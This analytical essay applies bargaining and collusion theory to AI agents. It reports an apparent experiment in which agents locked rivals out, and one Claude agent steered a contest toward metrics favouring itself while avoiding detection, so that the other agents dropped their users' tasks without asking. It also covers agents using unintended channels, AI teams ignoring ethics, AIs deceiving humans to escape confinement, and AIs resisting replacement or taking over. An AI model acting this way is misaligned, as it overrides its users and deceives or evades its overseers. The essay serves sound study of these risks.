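Economists call such a contract collusion-proof. In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, Martimort and Laffont (1997) worked out which contracts have this property when agents can communicate and make private deals but do not know everything about each other. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) proved, for a public good, that a principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. Roughly, the principal can write into the contract whatever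 the agents would have arranged for themselves. An owner who foresaw the false report could give the worker and the inspector 3.5 each and skip the inspection, and all three would end up as they do under the side deal.

The possibility of collusion can still be expensive. Suppose a firm needs two agents to do half a job each, and the finished job is worth 22. Half of all jobs are easy and cost each agent 4. The rest are hard and cost each agent 10. Only the agents can tell whether a job is easy or hard.

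| What the firm does | Profit on an easy job | Profit on a hard job | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks each agent separately, with no collusion | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Always pays 10 each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pays 4 each and gives up hard jobs | 14 | 0 | 7 |

If the agents cannot coordinate, the firm can fine them both whenever their answers differ. An agent who expects the other to tell the truth will then tell the truth too. But if they agree to call every job hard, their answers always match and they avoid the fine. The firm's best response is to offer 4 each and go without the hard jobs. Lying then gains the agents nothing, so the offer is collusion-proof, but hard jobs worth 22 and costing 20 never get done. The firm loses 1 on average and the agents are no better off.

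Tirole likewise points out that agents who can collude don't necessarily profit from it, because a principal who expects collusion will offer them less. In Laffont and Martimort's setting, too, the best collusion-proof contract is less efficient than the one the principal could have used without collusion. The agents in that setting know less about each other than the two in this example, which makes side deals harder to reach.

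Two copies of an AI model might not need to make a deal to coordinate. If each expected the other to answer "hard", both would do best to do the same, and the firm would see matching answers from agents that had never communicated.

### When side deals help the principal

An employer should sometimes welcome side deals between its agents. Holmström and Milgrom's *Regulating trade among agents* (1990) identified a condition for this, which Itoh's *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (1991) restates and explains. Each agent must be able to see how hard the other is working, which the employer cannot, and the luck that affects their results must not be too similar.

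An employer might have two salespeople who each need at least 8 in pay to make hard work worthwhile. Hard work adds 20 to each one's sales, and luck moves those sales up or down by 20. If the employer pays each of them half of their own sales, hard work earns them 10 more, so both work hard. But luck then moves each person's pay up or down by 10, and suppose each wants another 4 for bearing that risk. The employer has to pay each of them 12 on average, and keeps 8 from each, or 16 in total.

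Now suppose the employer pays each of them a quarter of both people's sales. If their luck is independent, one person's good luck often offsets the other's bad luck. This halves the variance of their pay and, in the model, also halves what they want for bearing the risk, from 4 to 2. Acting separately, both would slack, because hard work now earns the person who does it only 5. But it also earns the colleague 5, so both gain by agreeing to work hard. If each can see whether the other keeps to the agreement, both will work hard. The employer then pays each of them 10 and keeps 20.

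If the salespeople, like the employer, could see only the sales figures, they couldn't police such an agreement. They could still promise to share each other's good and bad luck, but each would then have less reason to work. Itoh reports that these side deals never leave the employer better off.

The answer changes when the two have similar luck, because the employer can compare them. If they sell in the same market and always have the same luck, pooling their sales does not reduce the risk. The employer would do better to pay each half of their own sales minus half of the other's. The luck then cancels out, so the employer has to pay each only 8 and keeps 24. But this scheme fails if the two can make a side deal, since they can both slack without changing their pay.

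Let ρ be the correlation between the two salespeople's luck, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With these numbers, each salesperson wants 2(1 + ρ) for bearing the risk under pooling and 4(1 − ρ²) under the best comparison scheme. Pooling is cheaper when ρ is below one half, so the employer then gains from letting the salespeople make deals. When ρ is above one half, the employer should prevent those deals if it can.

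*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) discusses the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which lent to small groups of poor borrowers. Neighbours can see what a borrower does with the money much better than a bank can. Varian also shows that a principal does better with a monitor who makes good behaviour easier than with one who makes bad behaviour harder.

AI agents that share a computer system often meet the first part of this condition, since they can follow each other's work in more detail than their users can. But the employer in the example also chose a pay scheme that aligned the salespeople's joint interest with its own. Users who have never heard of each other and gave their agents only a short instruction have made no such arrangement.

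### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested a case of this kind in the August 2026 report that also described agents fixing prices. A Python program ran on a shared machine, and the researchers told each of three instances of the same Claude model to move it to a different programming language. Only one could succeed, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours, and ran 120 such episodes for each model they tested.

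A run could end by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one refused to carry on; or in a truce, when all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. It could also remain unsettled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In some of those, one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done.

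In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest in which each would produce its version of the program and the one that performed best would stay. One agent was working in Rust, a language known for speed, and expected to win. In reasoning that Anthropic quotes, it called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It wanted measures that would look neutral to the others but favour Rust, and it reminded itself not to be caught choosing a metric for its own advantage. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully and gave up the tasks their users had set them.

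In many of the runs that the agents settled by talking, however, they left notes apologising for what they had done, cleaned up after themselves, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

### Whether the contest was a failure

The contest gave one user the new program they had asked for and ended a conflict that could have left the program unusable. If each user cared only about their own language, the result was also Pareto efficient for the three of them, since any other choice would have made the Rust user worse off.

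But a win for Go or TypeScript would have been efficient in the same sense. A performance contest measures how well each program runs, which may have little to do with how much each user needs it. Suppose the Rust and TypeScript users would each gain 5 from getting their language, and the Go user would gain 30 because the Go user's staff can't maintain anything else. The contest produces a total gain of 5. If the agents had asked the users first, and the delay had left each user worse off by 1, the users could have chosen Go for a total gain of 27.

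If all three would have gained 5, asking would have lost them 3 with no benefit. The agents could estimate the delay, but they could not know what was at stake for each user without asking. They could also have left the Python program in place in the meantime, which would have done little harm if it still worked.

A separate problem is whether the agents had the authority to agree to the race. Someone who tells an agent to produce a Go version has authorised it to write one, but it is much less clear that they have authorised it to stake the whole task on a race, especially one proposed by a competitor that expects to win. If three building contractors arrived at the same house with different plans, they would be expected to phone their clients before agreeing to use the plan of whoever laid bricks fastest. The Rust agent's advantage came from the language it had been assigned and the test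 it proposed. All three agents ran on the same model, so it did not win through better representation, as Opus agents did in Project Deal.

There are reasons to let agents settle such matters themselves. They knew about the conflict and their users did not, and in Holmström and Milgrom's theory this kind of advantage makes side deals useful. People delegate work partly to avoid answering questions, and an agent that stopped at every obstacle would be of little use. Anthropic acknowledges the difficulty. It wants agents that can finish tasks unsupervised but also know when to stop and defer to a person.

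This defence works well for small conflicts, such as which of two agents should use a shared machine first. It is weak when the settlement leaves a user with nothing they asked for. The truces that called in a human also left every task unfinished, but the users could still decide what to do. The contest was a failure for the two losing users, though a much milder one than the fights it replaced.

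Anthropic counts both kinds of ending as truces and gives no breakdown. The 98% therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, and a model could reach the same figure by always asking a human or by never asking one. The agents were also copies of one model, and copies may agree more easily than agents from different companies. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the situation is plausible. A more informative test would give the users different stakes, provide a person who answers after a known delay, and count how often the agents ask. It would also check whether an agent that concedes tells its user.

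### Whether groups behave worse than their members

Mythos 5's losing agents gave up their tasks only because they had met other agents. More generally, a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks. The agents in a team had different roles but a common goal, so they were not bargaining over conflicting instructions.

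In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on real actions by US federal agencies against companies. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits. A real lender had done this through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team wrote software. One program recommended news articles in a setting where false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

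With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters scored a sample of 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

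Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how the teams divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering the whole plan. Some agents with broader roles did raise ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from those who had gone along with the plan. In one software run, a reviewing agent that had built a more balanced system itself still approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation.

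The clients in these tasks got more of what they had asked for. The teams set aside the developer's principles, and the harm would have fallen on people such as borrowers and patients. These tasks are more like the dirty project than the programming contest, and they do not show that teams neglect their own users.

The result also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 on the news task, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. The researchers found no comparable gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, or for GPT-5-mini, whose teams struggled to send emails in the right format. Several generations of models have appeared since. The study covers only two kinds of work, and its human raters were crowdworkers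 rather than specialists in ethics. The study is good evidence that testing a model alone can miss how it behaves in a team, but only weak evidence that today's teams usually behave worse than single agents.

Anderson reaches a similar conclusion from real incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI agents coordinated through a channel nobody had intended them to use. Some agents cited what others were doing as a reason to carry on. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the channel may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so the group's influence on them is hard to measure.

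According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents. Anderson considers it an important open question how readily an agent will drop its own task for one a group gives it. Training agents to hold on to their tasks more firmly would make them less likely to concede, but it could bring back the kind of fighting seen with Opus 4.6. Training them to consult their users when another agent blocks them might avoid both problems, though the users would have to answer more questions.

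## Whether advanced AIs would bargain with each other and exclude humans

A user whose agent gives up a task can still complain, switch the agent off or try another one. Many writers on AI expect later systems to be far more capable than people and to control much of the world's wealth or weaponry. People might then be unable to switch them off. Several such systems with different goals would have good reason to bargain with each other instead of fighting. Humans would want to take part, but whether the AIs would include them depends on what the AIs could gain and on who can make promises that the others believe.

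### The argument for exclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, made the pessimistic case in 2022. He imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and thought they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humans. He reasoned that each AI could examine the others' programs to work out whether they would keep an agreement. Humans cannot reason reliably about such programs, so they could not tell a sincere promise from a false one, and an AI would gain nothing by making them a sincere promise.

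Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the last step in more detail the same year. Suppose humans decide whether an AI gets out of a secure computer, and they offer to release it in return for half of everything it later acquires. If the total is worth 100, an AI that shares ends up with 50 and one that cheats ends up with 100. The AI therefore has a reason to share only if humans would have kept a cheat locked up. If they recognise a cheat with probability q, and always release an AI that would share, cheating yields (1 − q) · 100 on average, so sharing is the better policy only when q is above ½. Humans who can't distinguish the two, but decide that an even chance of getting half is better than nothing, will release both kinds of AI and give neither a reason to share.

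Under the same formula, a modest request looks more promising. If humans ask for 1 instead of 50, an AI that hands over 1 keeps 99, and q only has to be above 1%. Soares doubts that even tiny requests would succeed. Once free, the AI could study how the humans had reached their decision and become almost certain that they had not looked at the right part of its program. If humans asked for a single star system, roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, the AI would need about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide to be certain enough to refuse, and he thinks a superintelligence could gather it.

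This answer assumes that the AI can still change its mind after its release. If it could permanently fix its policy beforehand, only the humans' chance of catching it cheating at that moment would matter. But the humans would have to verify that the policy was fixed, which is the original problem again. Soares adds that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to verify that could probably build one that wanted to help them, and so would not need to bargain.

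One of his readers pointed out that a second AI weakens the humans' position further. Suppose the first AI, A, knows that another company will soon release its own AI, B, without any checks. If A accepts the humans' terms, A gets 50 and B gets nothing. A could instead refuse, and agree with B that B will take everything and give A 75. Whatever share the humans ask for, A and B can find a split that leaves them both better off. Their bargain is efficient between the two of them and leaves humans with nothing, though A has to rely on a promise from an AI that isn't running yet.

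Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, thinks the conclusion does not depend on AIs reading each other's programs. He compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other by offering one of them its help. The offer is good, but the two powers talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. One mentions the offer to win a point in another dispute, the other responds with a better offer, and they settle the matter between themselves. They do this because they have had more rounds of negotiation in which to protect their interests, not because they feel any loyalty to each other.

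Stronger powers have not always combined against a weaker one. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, kept considerable independence for half a century by balancing Britain against France, and lost much of their leverage after Britain drove France out of North America. Frequent contact did not lead the two empires to join forces against the Haudenosaunee, perhaps because neither could trust the other with its share of the gains.

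### Merging goals

AIs that merged would not have to trust each other afterwards. Dai notes that companies take on higher agency costs when they merge, which arise when the people running a business do not fully serve its owners. If AIs merged by building a new AI to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, the new AI would have no interests of its own, so the merger might avoid most of those costs.

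Merging would also undermine one hope for human safety. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should think of a future full of highly capable robots as a foreign country to retire in. They won't have much to sell there, so they will mainly need the inhabitants to respect property rights. If the robots used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, they could not easily take humans' savings without endangering their own. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* answers that AIs able to merge would not need laws for that. The laws would then protect only humans, and the AIs would lose nothing by abolishing those laws.

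The protection Hanson describes could survive if several AIs stayed separate and relied on property law to deal with each other. But they might still keep the law for themselves and deny humans its protection. Colonial governments often strictly enforced settlers' property rights while ignoring those of the people who already lived there.

The post also concludes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works could hardly merge with one that does not, because the merged system could not both allow and refuse such control. If merging brings a large advantage, the AIs that remain most responsive to humans could miss out on it.

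Nobody can merge today's AIs in this sense, and the ability may develop gradually, which would give people some warning. Merging would also be dangerous for the AIs, since each would have to hand its resources to a successor that the other could have tampered with. They might reduce the danger by building the successor where both can watch and transferring resources in small steps.

### Reasons to expect less unity, or more mercy

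Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected in 2022 to the assumption that highly capable AIs would inevitably act as one. A few similar systems might well collude if they can talk freely and carry on when one drops out. But developers can instead use many systems that differ in training, knowledge and role, and limit the information they can pass to each other. If each of 20 systems has an independent 5% chance of revealing a plot, the plot has only a 36% chance of staying secret, compared with 95% if the systems are copies that always make the same decision.

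Yudkowsky replied that when 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it takes a certain hubris to think that people can prevent it. Drexler said that dismissing a promising approach required something closer to a theorem. They partly agreed, since Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but he asked what good that would do if someone built stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using the first systems to prepare defences while the defenders still controlled most of the world's resources.

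Drexler's proposal is more convincing for systems that one careful developer designs to answer questions than for AIs that rival companies or governments release with money and goals of their own. In the second case, nobody can choose the conditions. Variety among the AIs may not be enough by itself, since Lee's simulated markets kept some of their highest prices when sellers ran on models from two different companies.

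AIs that left humans out of their bargain might still leave them alive, because doing so could take so few resources. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Another of Soares's readers objected that an AI might well spend a tiny part of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living humans want. In the example of the clean and dirty projects, H needed a weight of a quarter only because A and B had to give up a quarter of what H stood to lose in order to spare H. If AIs had to give up almost nothing to spare humans, they would do so even if they gave human interests a weight close to zero.

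In 2024, Yudkowsky responded to a similar argument, that a superintelligence would spare Earth because it would give up very little by doing so. He wrote that a man with $170 billion does not give a stranger $77, although that is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's share of the Sun's light. He is right that the small size of a sacrifice is not in itself a reason to make it. But some very rich people do give money to strangers, so the outcome depends on whether an AI would care about humans at all, which bargaining theory cannot settle.

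Leaving humans alone might also require an AI to give up much more at first, because it puts the AI's plans at risk while humans can still build rival AIs or damage data centres. The reader who defended the argument that sparing humans would take few resources thought that an AI with slight concern for humans could still kill hundreds of millions of them while fighting for control or racing against other AIs.

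### Three powers of unequal strength

*The polarity problem draft* suggests that a world with several highly capable AIs is likely to be safer for humanity. One possible reason is that each AI might fear being the next victim if the others removed humans. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) provides a model for testing this. Each member of a group has some amount of power, and members who together hold more than half the group's power can remove the rest. The survivors then share the resources in proportion to their power, but they can likewise remove each other, and nobody can make a binding promise not to.

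Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs, A and B, have 46 and 44 units of power, and humanity, H, has 10. None of the three can act alone, since none has more than 50, but any two can remove the third. The table shows each party's share of 100 if the group in the first column rules and stays together.

| Ruling group | A | B | H | Without binding promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 51.1 | 48.9 | 0 | A next removes B |
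| A and H | 82.1 | 0 | 17.9 | A next removes H |
| B and H | 0 | 81.5 | 18.5 | B next removes H |
| All three | 46 | 44 | 10 | Stable |

A would gladly join B in removing H, because A would then hold 46 of the remaining 90 and could take everything. B foresees this and refuses. H refuses to join either A or B against the other for the same reason. No pair forms because its weaker member would be removed next, so all three remain and H keeps 10.

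Now suppose A can make B a promise, which it cannot break, not to remove B. B is then safe, and the two of them remove H. A gains 5.1 and B gains 4.9, and H loses the combined 10. Only A's promise matters, because B could never have removed A. Merging A and B would have the same effect, because a single AI with power 90 has no weaker member that could be removed later.

The result changes again if H can rely on promises too. B would rather rule with H than with A, because H's small power entitles it to only a small share, leaving B with 81.5 instead of 48.9. H also does best with B, so the two remove A, the strongest of the three. In this version, being weak makes humans attractive partners. H is excluded in the previous version because B can trust A's promise and H can't trust anyone's, which supports Soares's emphasis on verification. H has to be able to check the promises of others, but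 it doesn't have to make any binding promises itself.

That good result depends on the members sharing in proportion to power. If they can divide the 100 however they like, A can draw H away from B by offering H 30, B can then offer 40, and so on. Whatever the division, someone can make a better offer, so this game has an empty core, like the one between the two factories and the laundry.

H's safety in the first version is fragile as well:

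- If A and B have exactly 45 each, neither has a majority of their joint 90, so they can remove H without any promises.
- If defence is easier than attack, and removing someone takes 60% of a group's power, A cannot remove B with only 51%. The two can again safely remove H.
- If A grows to 51, A can remove both of the others alone.

A third AI can be just as bad for humans. Suppose A has 40 units of power, B has 31, a new AI called C has 24, and H has 5. Every pair strong enough to take over contains a member who would then remove the other, and any three that include H contain a member with more than half of their combined power. A, B and C together have no such member, because A, the strongest, has only 42% of the group's power. Those three can remove H and then stay together without any promises, because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two would soon remove the other.

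AIs would not be safe from each other either. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members have nearly but not exactly equal power, a ruling group under majority rule can have only 1, 3, 7, 15 (and so on) members. Twenty such AIs that could not make binding promises would therefore remove five of their own. The model omits, among other things, the cost of removing a member and uncertainty about who is stronger. But it shows that rivalry between AIs protects humans only under particular balances of power, and that more reliable promises between AIs can remove that protection.

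### When power is about to shift

Promises are also hard to trust when one side is growing stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) used it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the other 80. Humans have a 60% chance of winning today, so war is worth 48 to them and 32 to the AI. In five years their chance will be only 20%, and war will be worth 16 to them and 64 to the AI. A lasting even split would give both sides more than a war today. But in five years the AI will prefer fighting to any share below 64, so humans can count on keeping at most 36. They therefore do better to fight now, while war is worth 48 to them.

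If the humans' chance fell only to 40%, the AI would expect 48 from a later war, and humans could keep up to 52, so they would have no reason to attack first. Slowing the growth of an AI's power can therefore prevent a war even if nobody learns to make better promises. The same logic can push an AI to act early if it expects its developer to replace it soon with a better model, because its own power is then about to fall.

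### Whether trade would protect humans

If humans are useful to AIs, the AIs may prefer to keep them as trading partners. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

Suppose one hour of an AI's computer time can produce 100 units of research or service 20 racks of computers, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or service 2 racks in an hour. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 units of research for each rack it services, while the person gives up only half a unit. If the AI gives the person 2 units of research for each rack serviced, the person gets 4 units for an hour's work instead of 1. The AI gives up those 4 units but saves the 10 it would have lost by servicing the two racks itself. Some rate of exchange will benefit both whenever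 they differ in what they give up to do a job.

The principle guarantees only that trade can be better than no dealings at all. An AI that could take what humans own has a further option. Write T for what future trade with humans is worth to the AI, R for the value of the land, energy and materials it could seize, and C for what the conflict would cost it, including the risk of defeat. Trade is the better choice only if

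T > R − C

If T is 30, R is 50 and C is 15, the AI gains 35 from seizure, so it will attack even though trade is profitable. If C rises to 25, the AI gains only 25 from seizure, so peace is better for it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as AIs become more capable, because an AI then gives up more by spending an hour on menial work. But greater ability doesn't by itself favor trade, because it can also raise R. In the example, if an hour of computer time came to produce 1,000 units of research but could still service only 20 racks, an hour of human work would save the AI 100 units instead of 10. Human land and energy would also produce ten times as much research for the AI, so R would grow along with T. If the AI also became ten times better at servicing racks, an hour of human work would still save it only 10 units, while R would be ten times larger.

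Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but their numbers in rich countries collapsed once engines could do most of their work and the land that fed them had better uses. Similarly, if the energy needed to feed and house a person for an hour could instead run computers that produce 12 units of research, an AI will not trade it for an hour of human work that frees only enough computer time to produce 10. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think the outcome depends on which resource the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would have a strong reason to seize the power supply, whereas one short of chips might gladly trade energy for human work that would otherwise take up computer time. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are always more primes to find, so it always has a better use for its computer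 time than maintaining its own machines.

### Contract and property rights for AIs

Under present law AIs cannot hold property or enforce contracts, and Salib and Goldstein argue that this pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to replace it, as it would any faulty software, and will have the legal right to do so. The AI then has nothing to lose by resisting. They add that the company gets the benefit of the replacement while most of the danger of retaliation falls on everyone else, so this is another decision that puts outsiders at risk.

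They describe the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with made-up payoffs, listed here with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to punish the breach. On this argument, a legal right not to be switched off would not help either, because humans would lose about as much from it as the AI gained, so the AI could not trust them to keep honouring it.

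Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. For example, an AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and in their model it is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get by a surprise attack. Rights would also give AIs something to lose, so fines and bans could deter them from lesser offences. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their affairs private, because those rights could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it.

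The case has some support from human affairs. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. But those groups were all human, and each usually had the means to hurt the other.

Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic is weaker than it looks. They ignore the possibility that later gains may be worth less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals, but more deals are not always enough. If the first deal is worth 3 and each later deal is worth δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI meets that condition if it discounts the future by less than about 20% a year. With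 one deal a year, it would have to discount by less than 0.06% a year, and almost nobody is that patient. Only future trade deters an attack, since an AI that has already earned 5,001 from past deals can keep it and attack anyway. The model also holds the prize at 5,000, even though years of trade would make humans richer and so more worth robbing.

Fear of attack could also prevent peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside peace, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. When trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will stay peaceful. When it is worth 6,000, an even chance is enough. They suggest granting AIs rights while they are still weak, to signal that humans mean to cooperate. The signal would be believable because humans would be giving up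 profits they could have kept.

Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by letting them buy computers, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack at once, so in the worst case rights only delay the war. They concede that the delay could make the war much worse if the AI used it to become too strong to need humans or fear them. Their remedies include legal limits on self-improvement and a system that would cripple chip production if an AI took over. That system would deter an AI only if the AI believed the threat.

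The reply depends on the assumption that an AI without rights would attack immediately. If developers can keep such an AI under control, or give it goals close enough to their own, granting it rights adds a new risk while doing little to reduce the existing one. Salib and Goldstein think that humans would unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening incident. But by then, many people might work for AIs or depend on them for income, and would lose money if AIs lost their rights.

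The model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. In practice, an AI might trade with the firms that make chips and the countries that host power stations, and gain nothing from trading with anyone else. People outside these trades would be safe only if the AI's trading partners insisted on it. Under the three-power model, the AIs could use their wealth to strengthen each other against humans, although a human court would presumably refuse to enforce a contract for that purpose.

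### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also be excluded without any AI attacking them or agreeing to exclude them. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes one way this could happen. Companies automate their management and production, and the most fully automated ones outcompete the rest. These companies come to trade mainly with each other, in steel, machinery, energy and computing, and form what Critch calls a production web. As the web grows, it gradually uses up or spoils things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

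Each trade in this story can be efficient for the companies that make it, so making deals faster and cheaper only speeds up the process. A company that held back to protect the water supply would lose business to competitors that didn't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to governments and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs, institutions lose that reason to look after people. Institutions can also weaken one another, as when companies that employ nobody use their profits to shape the law. Suppose 70 of every 100 in government revenue comes from people's work, and a policy that harms workers would cut their output by a tenth. The policy would cost the government 7. If only 5 of every 100 came from people's work,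 it would cost 0.5, and a modest payment from an industry that wanted the policy would cover the loss. This change weakens the workers' position, just as a bargainer's position weakens when the other side finds a good alternative.

The main objection to both accounts is that AIs that really served their owners would warn them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in response to Critch that the machines in the story must already be failing to do what people want. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, and they could tell their companies' AIs so. If any company that held back alone would lose out, the same AIs should be good at negotiating a limit that binds them all. This would be a helpful bargain, like the shared safety standard.

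The objection is strong against a scenario in which everyone dies, because the companies' owners would die too. It is weaker against a scenario in which the owners do well and other people lose their influence. Owners don't need to negotiate limits on harms they can pay to escape, and people with no property and no work to sell have little to offer them in exchange for such limits.

States that live on oil revenue give some idea of how governments behave when they do not depend on their people's work. Many are autocracies, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument would suggest. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its voters kept control of the money because they had working institutions in place. They could also still strike, run the country's businesses and serve in its army, which are forms of leverage that people in an economy run by AI might have lost.

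## Future people, animals and others who cannot take part

Workers replaced by machines lose the power to withhold their labour, but some outsiders never had such power. People who will be alive in 2200 cannot refuse a deal that others sign today, and neither can a hen, a person with a severe intellectual disability, or an AI system that its owner can delete. None of them can offer payment or go on strike, so more efficient bargaining does not help them directly. Their protection has to come from those who do take part, or from rules that somebody else enforces.

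### Justice as a deal between near-equals

Some philosophers have concluded that justice does not cover those who have nothing to bargain with. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that people keep to rules of property because goods are scarce, nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, and everyone gains from the rules. He then imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He wrote that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people, and the creatures would own things only by human permission.

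Baier's *Hume on Resentment* (1980) points out that such creatures could obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their low position, but could not make others feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought animals were in this position. He also wrote that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to treat American Indians the same way and to drop even the restraints of humanity, so in his own example gentleness had already failed to protect the weaker side.

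David Gauthier built a complete moral theory on a similar basis in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier argues that moral rules are the ones self-interested people would accept after rational bargaining. People benefit from being the kind who keep to these rules, because others will cooperate only with such people. Gauthier does not let bargainers profit from having first made each other worse off, which rules out threats like the one that strengthened A against B in the earlier examples. But this restriction applies only between people who have something to gain from cooperating. Animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall, in Gauthier's words, "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

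Eggers argues in *A challenge to contractarianism* that Gauthier's theory excludes those whom the others would gain nothing by including. A common misreading is that it excludes people merely because they cannot speak or sign, but the agreement is hypothetical, so nobody has to do either. As with trade between humans and AIs, a stronger party will prefer robbery if what it could seize is worth more than future trade plus what it would lose in a conflict. It would lose nothing in a conflict with Hume's creatures, so they are safe only if future trade with them is worth more than everything they own. Even a brilliant AI negotiator could do little for them, because it would have nothing to offer or withhold.

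### Replies to Hume and Gauthier

Brian Barry objected in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that people normally think justice matters most where power is most unequal. In his view, a theory that stops applying there is no longer about justice. He preferred to ask whether everyone affected, strong or weak, could reasonably accept the terms of an arrangement.

Martha Nussbaum made a different objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). In contract theories, the people who make the rules are also the people the rules are for. She argued that adults of similar ability could instead draw up principles that also cover children, disabled people and animals. She also denied that people live together only for what they can get out of it. In 1975, for example, the US Congress gave disabled children an enforceable right to free public schooling, and the case for the law did not depend on those children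 repaying the cost.

What a person can contribute also depends partly on other people's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) explains that many of the limits disabled people face come from buildings, technology and social practices as well as from their impairments. For example, a wheelchair user cannot work in an office that someone chose to make reachable only by stairs. Someone may therefore have little to offer in one bargain because the people who made an earlier decision did not consider them.

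Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that the contract approach can require decent treatment for many animals and is more inclusive than Gauthier suggested. For example, if enough of the bargainers care about animals, they will insist on terms that protect animals.

Barry and Nussbaum have the better account of what people owe to the powerless. But Gauthier was trying to give a reason to someone who cares only about their own interests, and neither critic offers such a person a reason to include those who can do nothing for them. The mathematics of bargaining doesn't require including the powerless either. Anyone predicting what skilled bargainers will do should therefore take Gauthier's conclusion seriously, even if it is wrong as ethics.

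### AI systems with interests but no power

Nobody knows whether any AI system has feelings or interests that matter morally. If some do, many are in much the same position as Hume's creatures. They can reason and follow orders, but their developers can copy, retrain or delete them at will.

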